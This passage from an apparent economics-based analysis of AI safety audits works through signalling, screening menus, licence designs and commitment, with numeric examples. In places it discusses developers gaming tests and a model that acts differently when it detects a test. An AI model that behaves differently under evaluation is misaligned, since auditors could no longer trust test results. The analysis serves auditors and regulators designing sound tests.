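So far we have assumed that the auditor ignores the test results and that the developer knows for certain whether its system is safe. *Costly Persuasion by a Partially Informed Sender* (Jiang, 2024) drops both assumptions. A sender, such as a drug company, has some private evidence about its product and chooses a public test. The receiver approves the product if the result makes it confident enough, and even the most optimistic sender needs a test to win approval.

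A developer's choice of test can be informative. Suppose that, given their private evidence, one developer's system is 70% likely to be safe and another's is 50% likely. Each can choose a strict test, which unsafe systems pass 20% of the time, or a soft one, which unsafe systems pass 74% of the time. Safe systems pass either test 95% of the time.

| | Chance of passing the soft test | Chance of passing the strict test | Loss from choosing the strict test |
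|---|---|---|---|
| Developer at 70% | 88.7% | 72.5% | 16 points |
| Developer at 50% | 84.5% | 57.5% | 27 points |

The strict test is a greater burden for a less confident developer, much as education is for less productive workers in Spence's model. A confident developer can therefore choose the test partly to show its confidence.

Running the test also costs money in Jiang's model, and the cost can depend on whether the news is good or bad. A drug company has to treat patients who don't recover, so bad news costs it more. Good news costs more for an entrepreneur who pays engineers a bonus for each feature that works. If good news isn't too expensive relative to bad, the D1 refinement leaves a single equilibrium, in which each type chooses a different test. Every type except the least optimistic also picks a more informative test than it would if the receiver already knew its type, to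 deter imitators. The receiver learns more than it would from a sender with no private evidence.

If good news costs much more than bad news, the most optimistic senders expect the highest costs, because they expect the most good news. Different types may then choose the same test, even under D1, and the receiver can learn less than it would from an uninformed sender. For AI developers, bad news probably costs more, since they have to fix or explain each fault and may have to postpone the release. Good news could cost more if every passed stage of an audit led to a longer and more expensive one.

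In *The optimal choice of pre-launch reviewer*, Gill and Sgroi (2012) studied how tough a reviewer firms should choose for a new product. A tough reviewer is harder to satisfy, but a pass does more to improve consumers' opinions. They found that firms should choose either the toughest or the softest reviewer available, not one in between. The toughest is best when consumers start out sceptical and can learn little about the product for themselves, which seems to describe the position of outsiders judging a dangerous AI capability.

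The result depends partly on flexible prices, because a firm can charge more after passing a tough review and cut its price after failing a soft one. Clearance is all or nothing, so a developer interested only in clearance would take the soft test if the auditor would clear its system after either one. More developers would choose tough tests if passing them brought another benefit, such as fewer restrictions on the release.

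### What could serve as a signal in AI

Real developers have no standard burden they can take on by the week. *Decoding Intentions*, a policy brief from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, divides costly signals in AI into four kinds. They differ in when the sender bears the burden and in whether its later conduct changes the size of that burden.

| Kind of signal | When the sender pays | Effect of later conduct on the cost | Example in AI |
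|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later | It pays only if it breaks its word | Public commitment to test models |
| Sunk cost | At once | None | Investment in testing facilities |
| Installment cost | Later, once or repeatedly | None | Continuing verification of AI systems |
| Reducible cost | At once | It can recover some of the cost | Investment in more interpretable models |

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines whether costly signals could convince rival countries that the United States would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. It concludes that sunk and installment costs would work badly. An aggressive state faces the same costs as a restrained one but gains more from being believed, so it will accept them and wait for its chance. The stakes for a company are smaller, but an unsafe developer may also gain more from clearance than a safe one, for example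 if its system is dangerous because it is unusually capable.

Delaying a release doesn't prove a developer is safe if the delay costs safe and unsafe developers the same amount. Suppose clearance is worth 100 to every developer and a three-month wait costs each of them 60 in lost sales. Safe and unsafe developers both keep 40, so both will wait. The delay may even cost an unsafe developer less if it needs the time for repairs. Spending money on a testing facility fails for the same reason. At best, it shows which developers can afford the facility, and a small company with a safe system may not be able to.

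Deep access comes closer to meeting the cost condition, because auditors who can examine internal records and unprotected models are more likely to find faults in an unsafe system. But it also imposes a cost unrelated to safety. Brundage points out in *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment* that the information needed to prove a system harmless may compromise security, privacy or intellectual property. If exposing secrets cost every developer 30 in the example, 3.5 weeks of testing would be enough to deter unsafe developers from imitating safe ones, but a safe developer would keep only 52.5, compared with 75 if access put no secrets at risk.

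Brundage suggests using a neutral auditor who confirms particular claims without sharing the underlying evidence. This would reduce the burden on honest developers without making it easier for others to cheat. But an unsafe developer might still be able to choose which model the auditor sees, and giving deep access would then be little more of a burden for it than for a safe developer.

A financial bond is a reducible cost. The developer deposits money and loses it if its system causes serious harm. If 40% of unsafe systems and 2% of safe ones caused such harm, a bond of 250 would cost an unsafe developer 100 on average, which is as much as it would gain from clearance, and a safe one only 5. The bond would therefore deter the unsafe developer, and would be a much cheaper signal for the safe one than five weeks of testing. It would also deter a rich unsafe developer, which could afford the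 bond but would still expect to lose as much as it gained.

A bond is harder to use when the harm may be rare, slow to appear or hard to trace to one system. If only 5% of unsafe systems led to forfeiture, the bond would have to be 2,000, and a safe developer would lose 40 on average. Few small developers could deposit that much. Patell and Guest raise a similar doubt about putting national assets in escrow, because the assets might have to be worth more than an enormous gain from breaking the commitment. They still consider reducible costs among the more promising signals, because these don't depend on anyone being willing to punish a broken promise.

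A binding pledge puts almost no burden on an honest developer, so it distinguishes safe developers from unsafe ones only if the penalty for breaking it, multiplied by the chance of being caught, exceeds the gain. Embarrassment alone may not deter a company with a very profitable product. Brundage proposes paying whistleblowers anywhere in the world who expose false claims of safety, as the US Securities and Exchange Commission does for financial fraud. This would raise the expected penalty for lying while leaving honest developers mostly unaffected.

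Pledges also become less reliable over time. In the standard models, types are fixed, but Patell and Guest note that a government's aims can shift when its leaders change or grow more powerful. Companies also replace their executives and come under new commercial pressure, so a signal that was truthful when the developer sent it could mislead an auditor a year later. Steps that the developer must keep up, such as hosting evaluators inside the company, at least give outsiders repeated chances to notice a change.

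Brundage judged that no pre-release testing had come close to giving outsiders the confidence he had in mind. They would need to know, among other things, that the developer's statements about risks were complete and that they would see any harmful change of plan in time to act. No single step in this list could show all of that.

### When AI makes signals cheap

AI can reduce the effort needed to send a signal. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) studied applications for coding jobs on the website Freelancer.com. Before AI writing tools became common, applicants who tailored their proposals to a job were more likely to complete it successfully, and a proposal one standard deviation more tailored improved an applicant's chances of being hired as much as bidding $26 less. After the tools became common, employers' willingness to pay for tailored proposals fell sharply, and tailoring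 no longer predicted whether the people they hired would complete the job successfully.

Galdin and Silbert then used data from before the change to simulate a market without any written signals. In the simulation, employers hired workers from the top fifth of ability 19% less often and those from the bottom fifth 14% more often. These figures suggest how much employers had learned from the effort behind a proposal. They don't measure what AI did to the site, because the simulation removed the signals completely.

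Much of the evidence in an audit is also written, and AI could help an unsafe developer produce a long safety report or detailed answers to an auditor's questions. In the example, if AI halved an unsafe developer's weekly cost to 10 and left a safe developer's at 5, separation would take ten weeks instead of five, and the safe developer would keep 50 instead of 75. If AI halved both costs, the safe developer would still keep 75, but the auditor would need ten weeks instead of five for each safe system.

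Cetemen and Ozdenoren (2026), in *AI and the Market for Signals*, find a similar effect in a model of workers who can buy AI output and submit it as their own. Submitted work can still distinguish more able workers from less able ones, but purchases by the less able raise the standard that the more able must meet. Unless AI is very cheap, the most able workers work harder than they did before it existed. If workers can also sell their output and AI is abundant, what they submit no longer depends on how hard they work. Watermarks that identify AI output can make matters better or worse, depending on what the output is worth and whether workers can sell it.

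In *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling* (Vaccari, 2026), AI can prevent separation altogether, so that work no longer distinguishes abler people from less able ones. Less able people save more effort by using AI, so over some range they can improve their work with less effort than abler people who still work unaided. An abler person may then have to produce something far better to stand out. If the effort required outweighs the value of recognition, both types submit the same work, and this pooling equilibrium survives the D1 refinement.

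Vaccari's remedy is a second kind of evidence that AI can't easily produce, such as a supervised work trial. The difference in effort between more and less able people is larger in these trials, and enough trials guarantee that the two groups can be told apart. Adding only a few may just replace full pooling, in which the groups look the same, with partial pooling, in which some less able people still pass for able ones. The closest equivalent for AI developers is testing that the auditor runs or watches, but outside auditors seldom get much time with a system before its release.

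## Letting the auditor set a menu of tests

A menu of tests separates safe developers from unsafe ones only if the two groups prefer different options and the auditor sticks to the consequences it announced. Economists first worked out how to design such menus for insurance companies.

### How insurers sort their customers

Rothschild and Stiglitz (1976), in *Equilibrium in Competitive Insurance Markets*, studied a market where customers know how likely they are to have an accident and insurers don't. High-risk customers want more cover, so an insurer could identify them by what they buy, but only after selling them the policies. The insurer does better to design the policies so that each customer reveals their risk by choosing the one the insurer would have wanted for them.

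Suppose a customer has 100 and would lose 64 in an accident. High-risk customers have an accident half the time and low-risk customers a fifth of the time. Competition pushes premiums down to the average payout, so high-risk customers can insure the whole loss for 32. Low-risk customers would like full cover at their fair price of 12.80, but every high-risk customer would buy that policy too. The insurer therefore has to reduce the cheap policy's cover until high-risk customers no longer prefer it. If the value of money to customers is proportional to its square root, a common way to model risk aversion, the cheap policy can cover only about 14% of the loss.

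The policies must meet two kinds of constraint. A *participation constraint* requires that each customer like the policy meant for them at least as much as buying nothing. An *incentive constraint* requires that they like it at least as much as the policy meant for someone else. Here the incentive constraint on high-risk customers limits the cheap policy.

Only low-risk customers lose from this sorting, and nobody gains from their loss. High-risk customers get the same policy they would get if they were the only customers. If high-risk customers admitted their risk, low-risk customers could have full cover and nobody would be worse off.

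Rothschild and Stiglitz also found that competition can upset the arrangement. A single policy for everyone can't last, because a rival can offer slightly less cover at a lower price and take only the low-risk customers. But when there are few high-risk customers, an insurer offering a single policy can attract everyone away from the separate policies for high and low risks, so the market has no equilibrium. A monopoly auditor doesn't have this problem, but private auditors competing for clients might.

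### A light check and a deep test

In the running example, clearance is worth 100 to any developer, and a week of deep testing costs a safe developer 5 and an unsafe one 20. Suppose the auditor offers two packages. One is a light check that leads to restricted release (to limited users or with limited functions), which is worth 20 to either type. The other is a deep test of *T* weeks that leads to full clearance. As with the costly signal, the auditor at first ignores the test results and relies only on the burden of testing.

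The unsafe developer takes the light package if

20 ≥ 100 − 20*T*, so *T* must be at least 4.

The safe developer takes the deep package if

100 − 5*T* ≥ 20, so *T* can be at most 16.

These are the two incentive constraints. Both participation constraints also hold, since each developer gets at least 20 and would get nothing by walking away. If the law let developers release without permission, walking away would be worth 100 and neither package would attract anyone. Any length from 4 to 16 weeks separates the types. The safe developer does best at 4 weeks, where it keeps 80.

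Without the light package, an unsafe developer that doesn't take the deep test gets nothing, and the deep test has to last five weeks to deter it. The light package therefore shortens the deep test by one week, which is worth 5 to each safe developer and 8 to the auditor for each safe system it tests.

The light package saves the auditor an average of 5.6 per developer, but it lets unsafe systems reach some users. If each restricted release of an unsafe system did the public 30 of harm, a tenth of the harm from full release, the package would cause an average of 9 of harm per developer. That is more than the saving, so the auditor would do better to offer five weeks or nothing. With these numbers, the light package is worth offering only if the harm from a restricted release is below about 19.

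### When the test makes mistakes

Now suppose that clearance depends on the result. To keep the arithmetic simple, ignore the weekly costs and let the auditor impose a penalty *F* on any developer that chooses the deep test and fails it. A developer whose system passes with probability *q* then expects

100*q* − *F*(1 − *q*)

from the deep test, compared with 20 from the light package. Safe systems pass 95% of the time. The penalty needed to keep unsafe developers away depends on how often their systems pass:

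| Unsafe systems that pass | Smallest penalty with a light package | Smallest penalty without one | What a safe developer keeps, with the light package available |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | any above 0 | 25 | about 95 |
| 60% | 100 | 150 | 90 |
| 74% | 208 | 285 | 85 |
| 90% | 700 | 900 | 60 |
| 95% | none works | none works | – |

The safe developer prefers the deep test as long as *F* is no more than 1,500, since at 1,500 it expects 95 − 75 = 20. If unsafe systems pass as often as safe ones, both types of developer face the same gamble, so any penalty that deters one also deters the other.

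The row for 74%, about where a single compulsory test became useless in this example, shows how much the choice can add. With a large enough penalty, the same test separates the types completely, because an unsafe developer knows that choosing the test would be a bad bet. The test now only has to fail unsafe systems more often than safe ones, even if it catches few of them.

This relies heavily on developers knowing their own type. A real developer has only an opinion about whether its system is safe, and the size of the penalty determines how confident it must be to take the deep test. When unsafe systems pass 60% of the time and the penalty is 100, even a developer that thinks its system has only a 10% chance of being safe takes the deep test, because it expects 27 from it. With a penalty of about 480, only developers that are at least 75% confident take it. The higher penalty seems better,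 since 75% is also the confidence the auditor needs before it clears a system, and a safe developer that is sure of itself still expects 71.

A longer menu could reveal finer differences in confidence. *Truthful and Admissible Principal–Agent Testing with Nuisance Parameters* (2026) reviews work from 2025 on menus that get a party to disclose the probability it privately assigns to each of two possibilities. The tester then performs as well as if it had known that probability from the start.

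### A menu against one compulsory test

When every developer has to take the same test, the penalty doesn't change who takes it. The public therefore still gains, before testing costs, only 12.5 per developer from the weak test, which unsafe systems pass 60% of the time, and 48.5 from the better test, which they pass 20% of the time.

With a menu that separates the types, only safe developers take the deep test, and 95% of them pass. The public gains 66.5 per developer with either test, minus the harm from restricted releases. If that harm is 30 for each unsafe system, the net gain is 57.5 per developer. The menu is therefore better than making either test compulsory, by a much larger margin for the weak test. The auditor also runs only 700 deep tests instead of 1,000.

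Most of this advantage comes from letting developers decline the deep test. If the auditor offered only the deep test, with a penalty of 150, and let developers refuse it, unsafe developers would stay away and the public would gain the full 66.5. Adding the light package lowers the penalty to 100 but exposes some users to unsafe systems. The light package rewards unsafe developers for revealing themselves, and the auditor should offer it only when it can't make the penalty large enough.

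That may often be the case, because a developer can't lose more than it has, which lawyers and economists call *limited liability*. Suppose the most an auditor can collect is 60. An unsafe developer with a 60% chance of passing then expects 60 − 24 = 36 from the deep test, so the light package must be worth at least 36 for the developer to choose it instead. If the auditor can't impose any penalty, the light package must be worth 60, and a restricted release that valuable would probably reach a lot of people. Announcing a larger penalty doesn't help, since a developer with assets of 60 treats a penalty of 1,000 as one of 60. The auditor can collect the penalty as a deposit before the test to avoid finding out afterward that the developer can't pay.

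Brundage and colleagues warn that giving companies "something for nothing", such as a broad liability shield for submitting to shallow audits by unqualified auditors, would leave almost everyone worse off. In the example, with a penalty of 100, a light package worth 90 or more would have this effect, because safe developers would then have no reason to take the deep test either.

### When developers can game the test

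So far, we have treated an unsafe system's pass rate as fixed, but a developer may be able to raise it without making the system safer, for instance by training the model on similar questions. In *Test Design under Falsification*, Perez-Richet and Skreta (2022) work out the best test when the party being tested can secretly falsify the test's inputs. Their main example is the "defeat device", software that made cars pollute less during emissions tests than on the road.

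In the model, each car has a true quality, and the regulator wants to approve every car at or above zero. Manufacturers always want approval. They can make a car look better than it is, but the more they exaggerate, the more it costs them. The best test sets the official passing standard above the true one, so the makers of some good cars have to cheat a little to reach it. It may also approve some bad cars to give their makers less reason to cheat.

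One of the illustrations has quality spread evenly from −3 to 2 and approval worth 1 to the manufacturer. Faking an improvement of size *d* costs *k* × *d*/(1 + *d*), where *k* sets how expensive falsification is. Working through the formulas gives these results:

| Cost of falsification (*k*) | Official standard | Good cars approved | Cars just below zero approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 100% | 0% |
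| 1.3 | 2 | 100% | 13% |
| 1 | 2 | 80% | 13% |
| 0 | any | 0% | 0% |

In the first row, the maker of a car at zero would have to fake an improvement of 1, which costs exactly what approval is worth. Bad cars would need a larger improvement, so their makers don't try. The maker of a good car at 0.5 fakes an improvement to 1, at a cost of two thirds of the value of approval. Perez-Richet and Skreta call this *productive falsification*, because the regulator benefits when makers of good cars cheat. The result is perfect for the regulator but expensive for those makers.

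As cheating gets cheaper, the regulator eventually can't raise the standard any further. It then has to give cars just below zero a small chance of approval, which serves the same purpose as the light package. When cheating gets cheaper still, it must also reject some good cars, because otherwise too many makers of very bad cars would aim for the standard. If cheating is free, all cars look alike and the test is worthless. In this illustration, the regulator then rejects every car because the average car is bad.

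Detecting falsification helps most when falsifying costs the manufacturer little. In a version with only two types of car and a regulator that sees exactly how much each manufacturer falsified, the best test gives at least half the benefit of full information, even if falsifying costs nothing. This test reports a range of grades. When the regulator sees falsification, it trusts every grade less, so borderline grades that would have earned approval no longer do, and the manufacturer loses by cheating. Perfect detection is a strong assumption, however. An auditor of AI systems would need access to training records to see how much a developer had trained its model specifically to pass the test.

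The same reasoning applies to the menu of light and deep packages. Suppose an unsafe developer can spend 10 to raise its chance of passing the deep test from 20% to 60%. A penalty of 25 would have been more than enough to deter a developer that didn't prepare, but one that does can expect 60 − 10 − 10 = 40 from the deep package, twice what the light package offers. The penalty has to be 75 to deter this. An auditor should therefore set the menu according to how often unsafe systems pass after their developers have prepared for the test.

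*Dynamic Test Design* (Cetemen and Dilmé, 2026) studies a principal, such as an employer, who can keep testing an agent before deciding whether to hire them, while a bad agent can pay to fake the evidence. Deterring this manipulation limits how intensively the principal can test at any moment, so testing harder is not always better. *Score-based mechanisms* (2024) extends the theory of falsifiable evidence to costly screening, and finds that in several leading cases the best design can use only a score, with a third party making the decision.

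### Charging for the chance to prove compliance

Instead of a penalty, an auditor can use an entry fee, which the developer pays before the test and doesn't get back. In the example without a light package, a fee of 60 deters an unsafe developer that would pass 60% of the time, whereas a penalty would have to be 150. The auditor can therefore still screen a developer that has only 60 to lose. But safe developers pay the fee too, so they expect to keep only 35, compared with 87.5 under the penalty.

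Statisticians have developed this idea for drug trials. With an ordinary test, a company that knows its drug is a placebo may still run a trial and hope for a lucky result. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) explains that such a test isn't *incentive compatible*, meaning it doesn't discourage companies with bad products from applying. Tetenov (2016) solved this by tying the threshold for passing to the cost of the trial and the benefit of approval. If approval is worth ten times what the trial costs, the test must pass a placebo no more than one time in ten.

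*Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (Bates, Jordan and colleagues, 2022) replaces the single threshold with a menu. The company pays to enter and, before producing any data, picks one of several licences. Each licence sets the company's reward according to the data, so stronger evidence can earn more. If a company with a worthless drug can't expect to recover its costs under any licence on the menu, it stays out. Bates and colleagues show that these menus, and only these, give the regulator the best worst-case result.

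### Licences for AI providers

In *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, Singh, Rodemann and colleagues apply this approach to AI and ask which rules a regulator can enforce with it. A provider pays a fee and chooses a licence from the regulator's menu. The regulator then tests the provider's service without seeing the model's weights or training data. The licence specifies how the test results determine the maximum price the provider may charge for its service, up to a fixed cap.

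A good menu must meet two conditions. The first, which Singh and colleagues call *obedience*, is that no provider that breaks the rule can expect to recover the fee from any licence. The second, *feasibility*, is that every provider that complies can expect a profit from at least one licence. These serve as the incentive and participation constraints. When both hold, every non-compliant provider chooses to stay out of the market and every compliant one enters.

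The simplest licence pays the full cap for a pass and nothing for a failure. With a fee of 15 and a cap of 250, it is obedient if non-compliant providers pass at most 6% of the time, and feasible for a compliant provider that passes more often than that. An ordinary test can be too lenient or too strict. In a small simulation with the fee at 15% of the prize, all the non-compliant providers entered once the test passed more than 15% of them. When the test was too strict, compliant providers passed so rarely that they also stayed out.

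A licence can also build up its value one test item at a time. Suppose the rule is that a model must refuse more than 90% of dangerous requests. The licence starts at the value of the fee. Each refusal multiplies it by 1.1 and each failure to refuse multiplies it by 0.1. For a model that refuses exactly 90% of requests, the average multiplier is

0.9 × 1.1 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 1,

so the provider can expect only its money back. At 80%, the licence loses a tenth of its value per request on average, and at 99% it gains 9%. The provider chooses how much to stake on each item, so a confident provider can choose bigger swings. Singh and colleagues prove that, with enough test items, a menu of such licences meets both conditions for any rule about an average score.

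#### Which rules a menu can enforce

The paper's main theorem is that a menu can keep out all non-compliant providers and no others if and only if the set of forbidden results is convex and closed. Convex means that whenever two services break the rule, a service that switches between them at random breaks it too. The set must also include its own boundary, a more technical requirement, to be closed. The paper calls such a set a *credal set*, a term from the theory of imprecise probability.

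A checklist can easily violate the condition. Suppose a model must refuse more than 90% of dangerous requests about biology and more than 90% of those about hacking:

| | Biology requests refused | Hacking requests refused | Complies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 99% | 83% | no |
| Model B | 83% | 99% | no |
| Random choice between A and B | 91% | 91% | yes |

Any licence's expected value to the provider of the random mixture is the average of its values to the providers of A and B. If the mixture's provider can profit from a licence, the provider of at least one of the two models can too, so no menu can admit the mixture and exclude both models.

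The proof in the other direction uses the fact that a flat surface can separate a closed convex set from any point outside it. So for each compliant provider, there is some way to score the evidence that gives that provider a higher average score than any non-compliant one. The regulator can rescale that score into a licence on which the best non-compliant provider only breaks even.

A regulator faced with an unsuitable rule can forbid all the mixtures as well, which keeps out some compliant providers. Or it can replace the checklist with an average across categories, which a menu can enforce. But models A and B both average 91%, so a 90% minimum average would admit them. This would allow the trade between biology and hacking that the checklist was meant to prevent.

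Singh and colleagues regard random mixing as a way to evade a rule without improving the underlying models. That seems too harsh on the example, since users of the mixed service do face a 91% refusal rate in both areas. But someone trying to misuse the service could repeat a refused request until the weaker model answered, so forbidding the mixtures is probably better for dangerous capabilities.

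#### What the experiments tested

In the first of three experiments by Singh and colleagues, the regulator banned three patterns of results, and a provider drew its results at random from all three. The provider got a valuable licence when the regulator compared it with each banned pattern separately. When the regulator also banned all mixtures of the three, the provider could not get a valuable licence and chose not to take part.

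The second used Waterbirds, a set of images in which most waterbirds appear against water and most landbirds against land. A model can score well in training by relying on the background instead of the bird. The non-compliant provider's model, trained in the ordinary way, often did this. The compliant provider trained its model to do well on the group of images it handled worst, which made it less dependent on the background. The fee was 15 and the licence cap was 250. After the regulator used 300 images to set up its comparison, the compliant provider's licence grew to the cap, while the other provider never recovered its fee. The difference came mostly from hard images, such as waterbirds on land.

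The third experiment simulated a fairness rule that limited the gap between two groups' rates of favourable predictions to 0.6. The menu kept non-compliant providers out, but it could also discourage compliant providers with a gap of 0.5, near the limit, from taking part, because the regulator's measure overstated the gap. Providers took part once the gap fell to 0.45.

In these experiments, the licences' behaviour matched the mathematical predictions. The experiments provide little evidence about how companies would respond, because nobody chose among licences with real money at stake and none of the models was a frontier system.

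#### What the result assumes

The theory assumes that providers know how their service will perform, care only about expected profit, and decide independently of one another. A cautious provider with a compliant service might stay out to avoid the risk of losing its fee. A non-compliant provider might enter at an expected loss if it wanted to beat a rival to market. The guarantees also concern only what providers expect before the test, so a non-compliant provider that entered anyway could get lucky and receive a valuable licence.

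The test results must also reflect how the service will behave after release. They wouldn't if the model acted differently when it detected a test, or if the provider changed the model afterwards. Singh and colleagues mention such gaming as a wider problem in AI regulation, but their theorem doesn't address it. They also warn that a regulator could perfectly enforce a badly chosen rule, and that entry fees may favour large incumbents.

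A licence's value can't fall below zero, so a provider can lose no more than its fee. This makes the design easier to apply to companies with few assets. But the design may be too lenient for the most dangerous systems, because a provider that causes a disaster loses only its fee unless some other law makes it pay.

### What the auditor would have to know

To write a menu, an auditor needs to know roughly what clearance is worth to developers, what a restricted release is worth, and how often safe and unsafe systems pass the test. The last of these is the hardest to find out, because it requires systems whose safety is already known. (How well present tests do is a question about evidence, and the answer differs by test.)

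In the example, the auditor has some room for error. Suppose it believes that unsafe systems pass 20% of the time and sets a penalty of 10, but they actually pass 60% of the time. Unsafe developers then expect 56 from the deep test, so all of them take it. The public gains 12.5 per developer, the same as if there were no menu and the test were compulsory. It would have gained 57.5 if the menu had separated the types, assuming again that each restricted release of an unsafe system does 30 of harm. The danger is that the auditor now thinks everyone who chose the deep test is safe, and may be tempted to approve those that fail.

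An auditor who is unsure how often unsafe systems pass can set the penalty well above the minimum. A penalty of 400 works for any pass rate up to 84%, and a safe developer still keeps 75, compared with 90 at a penalty of 100. If the penalty is above 1,500, however, safe developers also choose the light package, and the auditor can no longer tell them from unsafe developers by their choice.

A more basic difficulty is that the auditor must decide what counts as safe. Brundage and colleagues note that existing regulations contain few substantive standards for frontier AI. They generally require a company to have some kind of safety and security policy, but the level of detail required varies by jurisdiction. Some proposals would have governments set a maximum level of risk and let private bodies find efficient ways to stay below it. Until someone sets that level, an auditor will find it easier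 to specify the consequences of a deep test than to specify what the test should measure.

### Developers who differ in other ways

A menu sorts developers by whatever affects their choices, not only by safety. A safe startup that can't raise a deposit of 100 has to take the light package, so the auditor will conclude that its system is unsafe. An unsafe developer that expects to earn 300 from clearance, because its system is unusually capable, would take a deep test with a 60% pass rate unless the penalty reached 400.

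Skill at gaming tests causes similar trouble, because a high score might come from a safe system or from a developer that is good at tests. *Multi-dimensional Test Design* (2025) describes work by several economists on scores that reflect both what a tester wants to know and how good the subject is at gaming. Perez-Richet and Skreta summarize the lesson of that work as one kind of information crowding out the other. Insurers face the same complication when customers differ in several hidden ways at once, which Chade, Marone and colleagues (2022) study in *Multidimensional Screening and Menu Design in Health Insurance Markets*.

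The auditor can sometimes add a package for developers it would otherwise misjudge. If weekly testing costs apply again, the auditor could offer the startup a deposit of 60 with one extra week of testing. An unsafe developer with a 60% chance of passing would expect 60 − 24 − 20 = 16, so it would still prefer the light package at 20. A safe startup would expect 95 − 3 − 5 = 87. This works because the extra week costs an unsafe developer 20 and a safe startup only 5, and it would fail for a startup that couldn't spare the engineers. Each further difference between developers might require another package, which the auditor could design only if it knew about the difference.

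## When it matters who moves first

When the developer leads by disclosing information, the auditor can respond as it sees fit, but a menu of tests works only if the auditor keeps to what it announced. The running example shows how much that commitment matters.

The light check leads to restricted release, which is worth 20 to any developer. Suppose that restricted release of an unsafe system does 10 units of harm to the public. Only unsafe developers choose the light check, so an auditor that hasn't committed in advance to granting restricted release will refuse it, since refusal does the public no harm. Unsafe developers foresee this and expect to gain nothing by revealing themselves, so the deep test has to last five weeks to keep them out, just as it would if there were no light check.

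A bound auditor grants the restricted release even though it now knows that the system is unsafe. Unsafe developers would therefore give up 20 by imitating safe ones, so four weeks are enough.

| | Auditor not bound | Auditor bound |
|---|---|---|
| Weeks of deep testing | 5 | 4 |
| Public's gain from each safe system, after testing costs | 100 − 40 = 60 | 100 − 32 = 68 |
| Public's loss from each unsafe system | 0 | 10 |
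| Auditor's average payoff per developer | 0.7 × 60 = 42 | 0.7 × 68 − 0.3 × 10 = 44.6 |
| What a safe developer keeps | 75 | 80 |
| What an unsafe developer keeps | 0 | 20 |

The auditor gains 2.6 from commitment, and both types of developer gain too. These gains depend on the auditor being bound to its offer, not on who moves first. If the auditor announced the menu first but could still change it, unsafe developers would not trust the offer of restricted release, and separation would again take five weeks. Four weeks would be enough even if developers moved first, as long as a published rule forced the auditor to grant restricted release to anyone who submitted only a light check.

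The auditor can also benefit from announcing a test length first, even if the announcement isn't binding. When developers volunteer for testing, any length from five to 20 weeks can be an equilibrium. If everyone had settled on 12 weeks, the auditor's average payoff would be only 2.8. The auditor could move them to the better equilibrium by announcing that five weeks is enough. Developers could believe this because an auditor that expects only safe developers to volunteer for five weeks wants to clear those who do.

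### Promises the auditor will want to break

Rewarding a developer that has just revealed an unsafe system is one awkward promise. Testing a developer that has just revealed a safe one is another. Once a developer picks the deep package, the auditor can infer that its system is safe, and skipping the four weeks would save the auditor 32 and the developer 20. But if unsafe developers expect the auditor to skip the test, they will pick the deep package too. (The figure of 42 also assumes that the auditor completes the testing.)

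A private contract may not solve this, because both parties would like to change it. The commitment has to come from someone else, such as a legislature that fixes the length of the test, or from the auditor's concern for its reputation. Reputation could work fairly well in AI, where the same few developers return with each new system and would notice if the auditor started cutting tests short.

When a test is imperfect, the auditor may also be tempted to clear systems that fail it. Suppose unsafe systems pass the deep test 60% of the time, safe ones pass 95% of the time, and a developer whose system fails loses a deposit of 150. This example ignores weekly costs and excludes the light package. If only safe developers take the test, every failure is a false alarm, and the public would gain 100 from clearing each failed system. An auditor that isn't bound to reject failed systems would therefore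 clear them. Unsafe developers would then take the test too, since they would be cleared whatever the result and would lose the deposit only 40% of the time.

If the auditor cannot commit in advance, about one unsafe developer in ten takes the test. A quarter of the failing systems are then unsafe, which is just enough for the auditor to be willing to refuse them. The public gains about 61 per developer, compared with 66.5 if the auditor can commit and 12.5 if the test is compulsory. So in this example most of the benefit of letting developers decline the test remains without commitment, provided that developers who fail actually lose their deposits.

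### When evidence makes promises unnecessary

An auditor gains nothing by committing to its best plan in advance if that plan never requires it to do something it will later regret. Economists have found a large class of problems where this is true, and in all of them the informed party holds evidence that the other side can check.

In *A study in the pragmatics of persuasion*, Glazer and Rubinstein (2006) modelled a speaker who wants a listener to accept a request. The facts determine what the speaker can prove. The speaker chooses which proof to present, and the listener accepts or rejects the request. Glazer and Rubinstein proved that, when the number of possible situations is finite, any rule that is best for a listener who can commit to it in advance is also one the listener would follow without commitment. They also proved that the listener gains nothing by responding at random.

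In one of their examples, a speaker has done two tasks and wants to show that their average performance was better than the population's. The speaker can present only one result and will choose the better one. If the listener accepts anyone who beat half the population on the task they present, the listener will be wrong a quarter of the time. Under the best rule, the listener accepts only those who beat two thirds of the population, and is wrong a sixth of the time.

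The listener doesn't have to commit to this tougher standard in advance. Suppose the speaker beat 60% of people in the better task. Their other result must lie between 0% and 60%, and the request is justified only if it is at least 40%. If the two performances are independent, the chance of this is one third, so a listener deciding on the spot would reject the request. With a better result of 80%, the chance is three quarters, and the listener would accept. The chance is one half when the better result is two thirds, which is also the standard the best rule sets.

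*Evidence Games* (Hart, Kremer and Perry, 2015) reaches a similar conclusion for rewards that vary by degree. In its example, a dean wants to pay a professor what the professor is worth, while the professor wants as much as possible. Half of all professors have no evidence and are worth 60 on average. A quarter can prove that they are worth 90, and a quarter have evidence that they are worth only 30.

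If the dean doesn't promise salaries in advance, professors with good evidence show it and are paid 90. The rest show nothing and are paid 50, the average value of those who stay silent. To find out who has bad evidence, the dean would have to promise more for showing it than for staying silent, perhaps 55 for showing it and 45 for silence. Each group's salary would then be further from what its members are worth than 50 is. The dean therefore does best by promising the same salaries that professors would get without a promise.

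The same logic applies to any evidence that people can hide. They will show it only if they do at least as well by showing it as by hiding it, so a principal can't gain by extracting evidence that makes someone look worse. Hart and colleagues apply this to the right to remain silent, and conclude that courts should be allowed to treat a defendant's silence as evidence against them. Likewise, an auditor should not promise to ignore missing test results.

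*Mechanisms with Evidence* (Ben‐Porath, Dekel and Lipman, 2019) shows that, for a class of problems with several informed parties, commitment is again unnecessary and random rules have no value. The principal gets the same payoff in the equilibrium without commitment as from the best mechanism with it. The paper analyses the problem through separate disclosure games between the principal and each party. It also uses the result to solve certain models in which the principal can verify claims at a cost.

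### How well AI audits fit the conditions

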